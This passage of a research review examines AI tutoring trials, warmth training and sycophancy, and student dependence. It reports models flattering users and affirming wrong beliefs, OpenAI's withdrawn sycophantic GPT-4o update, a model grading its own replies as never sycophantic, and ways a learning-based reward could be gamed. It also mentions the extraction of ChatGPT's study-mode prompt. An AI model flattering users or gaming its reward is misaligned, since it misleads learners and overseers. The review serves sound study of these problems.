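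This assumes that the friendlier tutor teaches just as much per hour. Even then, a simple comparison of two groups would need more than 60,000 students in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the smaller effect. The Indian experiment achieved its result by using staff and a timetable to increase use more than sixfold. Nobody has shown that a tutor's manner can change use by anywhere near that much.

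The figure could be higher if warmth led students to practise longer and also to talk to the tutor after mistakes, since a good explanation then may teach more than an average minute of practice. A later trial in the same county comes closer to measuring this.

### Fewer questions and better answers

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, built a mathematics platform called NUMI and tried it with more than 6,000 middle-school students for one class period each. Everyone had the same videos, exercises and worked solutions, and a random half also had an AI tutor. Unlike Khanmigo, which waits for a student to ask a question, this tutor began a step-by-step walkthrough of the problem after the student's first mistake, without giving away the final answer.

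The researchers also randomly assigned students to one of two rules for moving on from an exercise. Under the "mastery" rule, students first had to answer three questions in a row correctly. Under the other rule, they could move on sooner. About a week later, everyone took a short in-class test on one topic they had practised and one they had not.

The table compares students under the mastery rule. Some averages are reconstructed from the published model, and all the practice figures are for the first exercise.

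| | No AI | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Questions completed | 9.8 | 6.9 |
| Questions answered correctly | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Next attempt correct after a mistake | 31.7% | 40.2% |
| Minutes from a mistake to the next correct answer | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| Correct a week later, practised topic | 37.0% | 40.2% |
| Correct a week later, unpractised topic | 33.9% | 34.1% |

Students with the AI tutor completed about 30 per cent fewer questions but got a higher share of them right and recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. On the test a week later, they were about three percentage points more likely to answer the question from the first exercise correctly (p = 0.065). For comparison, the researchers estimated that the practice itself brought a benefit of about four points for this exercise among students with neither the AI tutor nor the mastery rule.

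The result is weaker than it looks in the table. Among students who could move on freely, those with the AI tutor did slightly worse on the practised topic, though not significantly. The two differences almost exactly cancel, so the AI tutor made almost no difference overall. The researchers had predicted that the tutor might work better with the mastery rule, which makes the split more credible than if they had found it only afterwards. Oreopoulos told FutureEd that the trial offers "at least some hints" that AI adds something, which seems about right.

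The mastery rule is an even better test of whether more practice means more learning, because it increased practice and was assigned at random. Among students without the AI tutor, it nearly doubled the number of questions completed in the first exercise, from 5.2 to 9.8, and added almost seven minutes. It also made students far more likely to get three questions in a row right. A week later, they had retained no more from that exercise than students who had been free to move on. Their retention was an estimated 1.2 percentage points lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 6 points lower to 3 points higher.

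In NUMI, only the AI tutor used together with the mastery rule showed any sign of helping students remember. The logs alone would have been misleading, because in them the mastery rule looks like a success and the AI tutor seems to reduce activity. Some of this is specific to a single lesson, in which the extra questions came one after another. They might have helped more if they had been spread over several days.

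NUMI also shows other ways to get students to use a tutor. Under the mastery rule, students with the AI tutor went through an average of 2.3 walkthroughs in one lesson, and 42 per cent typed at least one substantive message about the mathematics. The researchers attribute this to the tutor stepping in after a mistake and to students having a reason to understand what went wrong. Khanmigo's chat window also opened by itself in the last months of its trial, but that is different from a tutor starting to explain the mistake.

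Changing the exercises may also work. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* describes a five-month trial by Chung and colleagues in high schools, in which the software adjusted the difficulty of practice problems to each student. These students did better on an unaided final exam than students who worked through a fixed sequence of problems. Adjusting the difficulty addresses the obstacle Chung described, because students don't have to know what to ask to get a suitable problem.

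### Frequent users

Earlier, smaller studies had found little connection between engagement with an LLM tutor and learning. In *Ruffle&Riley* (2023), people studied a biology lesson on the parts of cells, either by reading alone or with two conversational agents. The 21 people with the agents rated their engagement at 5.8 out of 7 on average, and the 15 readers rated theirs at 4.3. The two groups' final test scores were almost the same, at 5.19 with the agents and 5.07 for the readers.

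The longer paper, *Ruffle&Riley* (2024), reports that the first evaluation had four groups, which did not differ significantly in learning or engagement. This experiment is sometimes cited as a case of more engagement without more learning, but it had so few participants that it is weak evidence about both outcomes.

*Interact More, Learn More?*, a 2026 trial in a university marketing course, compared conventionally taught students with students who had an LLM tutor that drew on course materials. The groups did not differ significantly in interest in the course, confidence or academic performance. Among students with the tutor, more frequent users did no better on any of these measures.

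This last finding is only a correlation, and it could hide a real benefit. Struggling students may turn to a tutor more often, which would lower the average results of frequent users even if the tutor helped them. Face-to-face and non-working students used the tutor more in this course, and full-time students without jobs may also differ from others in how much they study. The conference abstract gives no sample size, so it is unclear how large an effect the trial could have missed. Still, the trial doesn't support developers using the number of visits as a measure of learning.

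### What human tutors changed in an AI's messages

Most of these trials did not adjust the tutor's manner, but in one British trial people did so message by message. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform gave either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. Each chat was randomly assigned either to a human tutor working alone or to LearnLM supervised by a human tutor, who checked every message and could edit or replace it.

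The chat started after a student made a mistake, so students did not have to ask for help. They knew that tutors might use AI, but the screen did not show which kind of tutor they had. The researchers measured learning by whether students could answer the first question of the next unit, which was on a new topic, before getting any help with it.

| Support after the mistake | Correct on the next unit's first question | 95% credible interval |
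|---|---|---|
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 66.2% | 61.1% to 71.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 60.7% | 55.8% to 65.4% |
| Pre-written hint | 56.2% | 54.2% to 58.2% |

The difference between LearnLM and human tutors was 5.5 points, with a 95 per cent credible interval of −1.4 to 12.4. Given the researchers' model, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true difference lies in that range. LearnLM was therefore probably better than the human tutors, but it may have been no better or slightly worse. The researchers measured the outcome soon after the chat, so it shows little about what students remembered later.

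The human supervisors sent 74.4 per cent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged and edited or rewrote the other 926. The researchers later sorted these edits by purpose, and the largest group (44.3 per cent) changed the pace of the conversation. LearnLM tended to keep asking why an answer was right after the student had lost patience. One tutor described the typical reaction as "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

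Another 19.5 per cent of the changes adjusted tone or persona. LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions, so it couldn't recognise a student it had already helped. One tutor liked to greet such a student with "Oh Sarah, it's you again" and said she valued that kind of rapport. Tutors also removed friendly touches. Nearly all the one- and two-character edits deleted or changed an emoji, and one tutor said that LearnLM's emojis seemed "a bit fake" and that students noticed.

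In Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's terms, the tutors made more edits for coordination than for positivity. They mostly tried to keep the conversation in step with the student, and their changes to its tone did not always make it warmer. If their instincts are right, a developer who wants rapport should work on when the AI tutor stops asking questions before adding more encouragement.

The trial can't show whether those instincts are right, because students in the LearnLM sessions never received the unedited drafts. Human tutors working alone could be as personal as they liked, and their students did no better than those in the supervised LearnLM sessions. But the supervised sessions also had personal touches, so the trial didn't compare a warm tutor with a cold one.

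Another trial suggests that a tutor's questions may matter more than encouragement. The SCALE Initiative's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes how Stanford University researchers gave some human tutors an AI tool called Tutor CoPilot, which suggested replies during online chats. Among 1,000 elementary-school students, those whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. Tutors with the tool more often asked students to explain their thinking, while those without it relied more on generic encouragement. The tool may have changed other things too, so the trial doesn't prove that encouragement is less useful than questions.

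Eedi's method would allow a direct test. Supervisors could edit every draft as before and check that both the original and the edited version were safe and correct, and the platform could then send one of the two at random. Separate comparisons for edits to pace and edits to tone would show whether either kind of edit changed how long students stayed in the chat, and whether it helped them do better on the next unit's first question.

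## What happens when a model is trained to be warm or liked

The supervisors in the British trial adjusted an AI tutor's tone one message at a time. A developer can instead train the tone into the model, either by giving it warm replies to imitate or by rewarding it for replies that users rate highly. Both methods change how the model answers every student, including those who are wrong. The main risk is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. A sycophantic tutor might tell Maya that 3x + 4 = 18 is a good next line because she sounds sure of it.

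### Five models trained for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five language models to sound warmer and counted their mistakes. They sampled 1,617 conversations from about 100,000 donated by ChatGPT users, balancing factual, technical, creative and other requests. GPT-4o then rewrote the 3,667 replies in the sample.

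Ibrahim and colleagues asked for rewritten replies that were empathetic and reassuring, validated the user's feelings, and sounded like someone talking to a trusted friend. The rewrites had to keep the same facts and a similar length, and could not use emojis. The researchers compared 50 rewrites with the originals to check that the rewriting had worked.

They then fine-tuned five models from 2024 (GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b), training them further on new examples to imitate. Warmth, measured by the friend-and-stranger score described earlier, rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes. Human raters also found the fine-tuned models warmer.

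All the models gave open-ended answers to 1,625 questions. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions made more errors on every task, and their error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. When asked whether the moon landings were real, an original model said yes, while its warm version replied that there were "lots of differing opinions out there" (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, university press release).

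The researchers also added personal remarks or wrong beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the original models did.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
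| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. But sadness clearly widened the gap, while anger and happiness did not significantly change it.

The study's headline figure is an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the averages are near or below the bottom of that range, so the range seems to describe the harder cases, such as particular models given emotional messages. The press release gives the increase as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is much smaller. If a model gets 20 per cent of questions wrong, 10 per cent more mistakes would raise its error rate to 22 per cent, while an increase of 10 percentage points would raise it to 30 per cent.

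Ibrahim and colleagues also report that warm models were about 40 per cent more likely to affirm a user's wrong belief. If this describes the same comparison as the 11-point increase, the original models answered roughly 27 per cent of these questions wrongly and the warm ones roughly 38 per cent, so the originals were already fairly sycophantic.

### Ruling out general damage

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the style of the examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models standard tests of general knowledge and grade-school mathematics. The warm versions refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and scored about as well on the tests, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A developer who ran only these checks would probably conclude that the warmth training had done no harm.

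The warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the gap in error rates only slightly, from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

In the most convincing control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning on these conversations did not in itself make models unreliable.

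The researchers acknowledge that the two sets of replies may have differed in more than warmth. The warm replies were also meant to comfort people and validate their feelings, which is closer to agreeing with them than friendliness needs to be. Maya's warm tutor is friendly but still corrects her. Nobody has tested whether training a model on thousands of replies like the tutor's would make it less accurate.

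Models became less accurate even though the facts in the replies they imitated were unchanged. The researchers suggest a possible explanation, which is that people who write warmly also tend to soften hard truths and avoid contradicting others. A model that learned from human writing may have picked up these habits along with warmth, so training it to be warmer also strengthens them.

"I don't think the takeaway is 'warmth is bad'", Ibrahim said of the results in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*. She advises users that a warmer answer isn't necessarily more accurate.

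### A discouraged student with a wrong answer

Suppose Maya writes, "I'm hopeless at this. I think the next line is 3x + 4 = 18." Her message expresses both sadness and a wrong belief. If the results carry over to tutoring, a tutor trained for warmth would be more likely to leave the mistake uncorrected than one without that training.

The risk may be smaller in algebra. The warm models could still do grade-school mathematics, although that test didn't include users insisting on wrong answers. The gap was also narrower when users deferred to the model, as many students do with a tutor. The study involved no students, so it can't show how often they would believe a wrong reply or repeat the error on an unaided test.

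Two other studies simulated students. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a standard knowledge test. Some versions of each question included a student's guess, such as "Is it distance decay?" The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, answered 68 per cent correctly when the question included no guess. A correct guess raised this by up to 15 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by up to 15. A student who already knew the answer could therefore get a correct reply about 83 per cent of the time, but a student with a misconception only about 53 per cent. For GPT-4o, the corresponding gap was about 8 points.

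Arvin worries that such tools would help strong students and hold back weak ones. But the models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't work through the question first, as a tutor normally would. They may also have treated the guess as evidence about the answer, which isn't flattery but harms Maya just as much.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested how AI tutors respond when a student argues back. They used language models to help write short conversations in which a student states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the student presses the tutor to agree. The student might appeal to her notes, ask not to hear that she is wrong, or defend the mistake with advanced terms that don't apply at her level. The subjects included mathematics, physics and economics. The table shows how often each tutor endorsed or badly blurred the misconception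 in its next reply.

| Kind of pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "My notes say I'm right" | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| "Please don't tell me I'm wrong" | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Advanced terms used out of place | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| All | 14.2% | 14.0% |

A tutor that gives in to one in seven such messages would serve a stubborn student poorly, but most students don't press this hard, so the rate in ordinary lessons is probably lower. Kasneci and Kasneci scored only the reply after the pressure, so it is unclear how often the tutor had already let the mistake pass.

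The true rate under pressure may be higher than 14 per cent. Two language models judged the replies, and the researchers settled the cases where the two disagreed. The researchers also checked 98 replies that both models had passed and found that 10 were sycophantic. If that proportion held for all such replies, the overall rate would be above 20 per cent.

GPT-5.2 was one of the judges, and it marked none of its own replies as sycophantic. A developer who used the model to check itself would have recorded a sycophancy rate of zero. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that correcting someone warmly and giving in warmly can look much alike, which is one reason the judging is difficult. They don't count a reply as sycophantic just because it is kind or cautious.

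### Novices with a sycophantic chatbot

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on real learners. In the study, 24 undergraduates who were new to machine learning were asked to repair two faulty programs, with 10 to 15 minutes and a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same analysis of the student's misconceptions, but only one had instructions to validate the student's ideas. The order of the chatbots varied between students.

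Students closed 49 per cent of the gap in performance between the faulty program and a fully repaired one with the ordinary chatbot, and 5 per cent with the sycophantic chatbot (p = 0.003). They had help while they worked, so these results show their performance rather than their learning.

A quiz before and after each task comes closer to measuring learning. Students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Their ratings moved towards the correct answers after they used the ordinary chatbot, including on points they had got wrong beforehand, but didn't change significantly after they used the sycophantic one. In the published statistical model, the difference between the chatbots was about 22 points for students who used chatbots less in daily life and, it appears, only about 4 for those who used them more. The number of statements that students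 got right did not differ significantly between the chatbots.

This experiment shows that agreeing with novices' mistakes harms them, but it doesn't show that warmth is harmful, because the two chatbots differed in whether their advice was right and students found both pleasant. One student said that a positive tone helped with "building rapport".

Most students didn't notice the sycophancy. Seventeen of the 24 described no difference related to it. Some students blamed themselves, thinking they had asked the sycophantic chatbot worse questions. Students rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, but they reported more engagement with the ordinary chatbot and thought their programs had improved more with it.

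### How ratings select for pleasing replies

The second way to make a tutor likeable is to train it on users' approval. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company describes the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning. Applied to a tutor and its students' ratings, it would work like this:

1. The model writes several replies to the same message.
2. Each reply receives a score, either from students directly or from a program that predicts their ratings.
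3. Training adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. The process repeats over a very large number of messages.

Suppose one reply tells Maya her line is wrong and another praises her start and moves on. If students prefer the second only 55 times out of 100, each round of training still makes such replies slightly more likely, and the effect builds up even if nobody intends it. Students can tell at once whether a reply was pleasant, but they may not find out whether it taught them anything until a test weeks later, when they are no longer rating it.

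There is good evidence that people prefer AI that agrees with them, at least when they discuss conflicts with friends, family and others. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people on such conflicts. Participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been in the right.

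Students may be less easily pleased when they have a problem to solve, because they can see whether it is going well. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, students didn't rate either chatbot as more helpful. But one student, who still believed the original mistake, rejected a correct diagnosis from the ordinary chatbot and gave it a low rating for reliability. Training on that rating would have discouraged a good correction.

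An invented example shows how much weight learning needs if it is to compete with approval. Students rate tutor A at 4.6 out of 5 and score 55 per cent on an unaided test. They rate tutor B at 4.1 and score 65 per cent. A developer who trains on ratings alone will choose A. Now suppose that the developer adds the test score, written as a fraction, with a weight λ:

reward = rating + λ × test score

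A's reward = 4.6 + 0.55λ

B's reward = 4.1 + 0.65λ

B scores higher than A when 0.10λ is greater than 0.5, so λ must exceed 5. A scores higher at λ = 1, by 5.15 to 4.75, and B scores higher at λ = 10, by 10.6 to 10.1. Choosing λ means deciding how much approval to give up for better results. At λ = 5, an extra ten percentage points on the test are worth half a rating point.

In practice, λ would have to be much larger, because almost every conversation can be rated but few lead to a test. If only one conversation in ten has a test score and the others earn just their rating, the score counts for a tenth as much on average, so B wins only if λ exceeds 50.

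Extra study time could make up for A's weaker teaching, as in the earlier break-even example. But if students started at 45 per cent and learning grew in proportion to study time, they would need twice as long with A to learn as much. Students in the Swiss robotics course preferred the tutor that taught them less, which suggests that ratings and learning can conflict in practice.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

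OpenAI has described a case in which training seems to have given too much weight to users' approval. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model turned out to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

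The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

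OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it hasn't published an experiment that removes only the thumbs-up reward. Still, the explanation fits the λ example well, where an extra reward for approval can change which replies score highest even if the reward for accuracy stays the same.

The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay a launch, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction would only partly help with a tutor, because a student can stay satisfied all term with a tutor that does her homework.

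### Warm and accurate at once

Several findings suggest that a tutor can be both kind and correct. In the pressure test, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same instructions, but when students asked not to be told they were wrong, Claude gave in half as often as GPT-5.2, and only 3.2 per cent of the time in physics. Models therefore don't inevitably give in to upset students. In the debugging experiment, a chatbot that corrected students was no less enjoyable than one that didn't.

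Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. For a tutor, the obvious equivalent would be transcripts of good teachers correcting discouraged students. The researchers leave open whether either method would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

Most companies that sell AI tutors don't train models. They write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues tested system prompts on three of their models, using the same warmth instructions they had used for the training data. Accuracy again tended to fall, but less than after training and not consistently. When users stated wrong beliefs, however, it dropped by as much as 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for the larger Llama. A school that asks a vendor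 for a friendlier prompt should therefore test it with wrong answers from students as well as plain questions.

### What developers say they aim for

ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI released in July 2025, works through a system prompt. OpenAI says in *Introducing study mode* (2025) that it wrote the prompt with teachers and other experts to encourage active participation, manage the load on students' attention, and get students to reflect on their learning. The aim is to help students "learn something—not just finish something".

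The software developer Willison (2025), in *OpenAI: Introducing study mode*, got ChatGPT to print what appear to be the study mode instructions. They tell the model to be "warm, patient, and plain-spoken" and to use exclamation marks and emojis sparingly. The strongest instruction, in capital letters, is not to do the user's work. This combination makes sense given the experiments so far, because it asks for a friendly manner without letting the tutor do the student's thinking.

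However, students can switch study mode off at any point in a conversation, so a student who wants the answer can still get it. The announcement also cites praise from students as evidence, but no test results. One student says that after three hours she finally understood a topic "well enough to feel confident". She may be right, but the same kind of impression misled the physics students at Harvard.

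Anthropic had introduced a similar Learning Mode for its model Claude in April 2025. Engadget's *ChatGPT's Study Mode will guide students to an answer step by step* describes both as Socratic, meaning they ask questions that lead students to a solution. Students annoyed by such questions could give the tutor lower ratings, so a company that later trains on those ratings may undo what its prompt was meant to achieve. OpenAI said in 2025 that it planned to train the study-mode behaviour into its main models once it had learned from experience and "student feedback" what works.

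OpenAI also publishes general guidelines for its models, called the Model Spec. In early 2025, the company summarised the default style they call for as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", and the guidelines also explicitly discourage sycophancy. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of how well models follow their makers' guidelines, points out that the withdrawn update went against them. In March 2026, OpenAI released its own tests of how well its models comply. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star" towards which the company keeps adjusting its systems. The document therefore describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the rewards used in training influence their behaviour more directly.

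Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to figures quoted in Willison's *7 posts tagged "sycophancy"*, sycophancy appeared in 9 per cent of these conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. A similar count for tutoring, with separate figures for students who were right and students who were wrong, would be more useful to schools than a general statement of aims.

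### Rewarding what students learn

A developer could also make learning part of the reward. Kasneci and Kasneci mention two efforts in this direction, Google's LearnLM and a project in which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to teach students how to solve problems instead of solving the problems for them. They caution that a model trained to teach well may still give in when a student pushes back, so developers would need to test for that separately.

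The practical difficulty is getting enough test scores. One source is students' unaided answers to the first question of the next unit, which the Eedi trial used and which take no extra work to collect. A test a week later, as in the NUMI trial, would measure retention better but produce far fewer scores.

Any such reward could also go wrong. If the tutor can predict the test questions, training could favour tutors that drill students on them or hint at the answers. The developer would have to keep the questions hidden from the tutor and change them often. Students who stop using the tutor would also need to take the test, or a tutor could raise its average score by driving away the weakest students.

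## Do students come to depend on the tutor?

Rewarding a tutor for students' unaided scores would give it less incentive to let them rely on it. Maya could come to depend on a tutor by letting it do her thinking, so that she does worse without it than if she had never had it, or by turning to it for comfort or company, so that she feels lost when it isn't there. Either kind of dependence can occur without the other. She might copy answers all term from a tutor she finds dull, or chat every evening with one whose help with algebra she rarely needs. So rapport could contribute to one kind and not the other.

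### Copying from GPT-4

The best-known evidence on student reliance comes from a Turkish high school. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran four 90-minute mathematics sessions with nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked through practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

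The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to three groups that differed only during the practice period. Some classes had just their notes and textbooks. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but came with the correct solution to each problem, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to offer hints without revealing the answer.

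The table shows average marks out of 100, reconstructed from the statistical model in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

Bastani and colleagues report that GPT Base lowered exam marks by 17 per cent, a loss of 5.4 points from an average of 32.1. The loss is about 0.19 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.04 to 0.35). GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm. Its students scored more than twice as high in practice as students without AI, but did no better on the exam.

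A better way to measure dependence is to compare students who have lost the tutor with similar students who never had it. Only the GPT Base group did clearly worse in that comparison. The fall in marks when the tutor is removed is a misleading measure, because people do worse without almost any useful aid. Marks fell by about 33 points when students lost GPT Tutor and by only 15 when they lost GPT Base, which would make GPT Tutor look more harmful.

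Many students seem to have copied GPT Base's answers. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" When the researchers sent that message ten times for each of 57 problems, GPT Base was right only 51 per cent of the time. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice marks about as much as its reasoning errors did, although students who followed the working should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily.

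The wrong answers could also have misled students. A second model in the paper allows for how often GPT Base got each practice problem wrong, and its estimates can be used to split the loss. An error-free GPT Base would have cost students 3.5 points on the exam. Reasoning errors, which occurred 42 per cent of the time, and arithmetic errors, which occurred 8 per cent of the time, account for the rest:

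3.5 + 0.42 × 2.9 + 0.08 × 9.9 ≈ 5.5 points.

On these figures, a tutor that never made a mistake would still do nearly two thirds of the harm. None of the three estimates is statistically significant by itself, so the split is rough. But newer models get far fewer school problems wrong, and students can copy from them just as easily.

Students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, so they had no obvious reason to stop using it. But the exam came straight after the practice, so the trial measured what students failed to learn in a single session. It doesn't show that they had become unable to work without AI, or that they couldn't have caught up the following week.

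### Free access that helped

An experiment in Berlin had a much more encouraging result. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students studied an excerpt from an economics textbook for 25 minutes, then took a multiple-choice test without the text or any AI. While studying, one group had only the text, another also had a GPT-4 tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes of reading.

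On average, access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. The researchers had predicted that students would do best with delayed access, because they would have to read first. Instead, students with unrestricted access scored 0.34 standard deviations above the textbook group and 0.21 above the delayed-access group. The abstract describes the second difference as significant, but its p-value was 0.066, and the confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 0.42. The experiment is good evidence that unrestricted access did not harm these students, but weaker evidence that it was better than delayed access.

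Students with free access still read the book. They read for an average of 5.7 minutes before their first question, then asked more as they went on. Students who had to wait for the tutor asked many questions once it became available, then fewer and fewer. Fischer and colleagues think the delay left these students with built-up confusion that they could have cleared up while reading.

Students with free access used a larger share of their messages to request summaries and other memory aids, and a smaller share to ask about concepts, though neither difference was quite statistically significant. A summary may be ideal for a multiple-choice test a few minutes later but much less useful a month later.

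The Turkish and Berlin experiments both used GPT-4 but differed in almost every other way. Age may have mattered. The Berlin students were at university, and the benefit appeared mainly among those who said they seldom put off important work. A class of 15-year-olds would probably include fewer such students.

The difference in tasks seems a more likely explanation. The Turkish students had problems to solve, and their practice marks counted towards their grades, so copying an answer could raise their marks immediately. The Berlin students had nothing to hand in. They earned 25 cents for each correct test answer, and the tutor could help with that only by helping them understand or remember the text. Giving the Berlin students a graded worksheet during the 25 minutes would test this explanation. If it is right, many of them would start copying answers too.

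The tutors also gave different kinds of help. The researchers had told GPT Base to follow students' instructions carefully, and it often gave wrong answers, while the Berlin tutor based its replies on the course text. Fischer and colleagues cite a study by De Simone and colleagues in which GPT-4 improved learning only when combined with teacher guidance, structured prompts and alignment with the curriculum.

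*Beware of metacognitive laziness* (Fan et al., 2025) studied 117 university students who wrote and revised an essay with help from ChatGPT, a human expert, writing-analysis tools or nothing extra. The ChatGPT group improved their essays most but gained no more knowledge than the others and were no better at applying it to a new task. Metacognition means managing one's own thinking, for instance by planning an essay and noticing when an argument doesn't work. Fan and colleagues suggest that students may leave this planning and checking to ChatGPT, a habit they call metacognitive laziness.

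The worry has since spread beyond mathematics. FutureEd includes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, in a growing body of evidence that students let AI do the mental work that leads to learning. FutureEd also says that no single study can settle how much harm this does.

### Would students rely more on a tutor they like?

None of these experiments isolated the tutor's warmth, but Fischer and colleagues make an argument that would apply to it. If chatting with a tutor is more enjoyable than reading, students who care about enjoyment as well as marks will spend more time chatting than is best for their learning. A warmer tutor would presumably make the temptation stronger.

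Their own results went against this argument, because free access didn't displace enough reading to do harm. But a tutor that answers questions about an economics textbook may not be very tempting. Students who cared less about avoiding boredom during the experiment gained 0.50 standard deviations from the AI tutor, while those who cared more gained almost nothing. That fits the worry better, since developers make tutors friendly partly to win over students who bore easily. The researchers made several such comparisons without adjusting for their number, so this result is only a hint.

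Trust could have a similar effect. Maya might check a neutral tutor's working but take a friendly tutor's word for it. People did trust the sycophantic model more in the experiments on personal conflicts, but that model took their side, and a friendly tutor doesn't have to do that.

The Turkish trial gives some reason to doubt that encouragement makes students reliant on a tutor. The researchers instructed GPT Tutor to be encouraging and to let students know they were "capable of working out the problem", but gave GPT Base no similar instructions. Students with GPT Tutor sent more messages, spent 13 per cent more time with the tutor, and did better on the exam than students with GPT Base. They were also much more likely to have a conversation in which they neither asked for the answer nor just repeated the question. These differences most likely came from GPT Tutor's rule against giving full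 solutions, and the trial can't show what the encouragement added. It does show that a tutor can be encouraging and get more use without leaving students worse off than they would be with no tutor.

The reverse combination, a warm tutor with no rule against giving answers, would be more worrying because students would find it pleasant to ask and it would readily give them answers. In the Turkish trial, students copied from GPT Base even though it lacked that warmth.

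### Comfort and company

The tutoring experiments described so far did not measure emotional dependence, so the best evidence comes from general chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week randomised experiment with 981 people, run by a team from MIT and OpenAI. The team assigned participants to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The team measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

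People assigned to a voice chatbot at first appeared less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to type, but this advantage shrank at high levels of use, especially with the neutral voice. Assigned personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to lower dependence. The engaging voice, the closest thing in the experiment to a warm manner, showed no general sign of making people more dependent.

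The amount of use was more consistently linked to the outcomes. In every condition, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to report more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and to socialise less. But the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so lonely people may have turned to the chatbot more often, heavy use may have made people lonelier, or both. Everyone in the experiment had a chatbot, so it also can't show how they would have fared without one.

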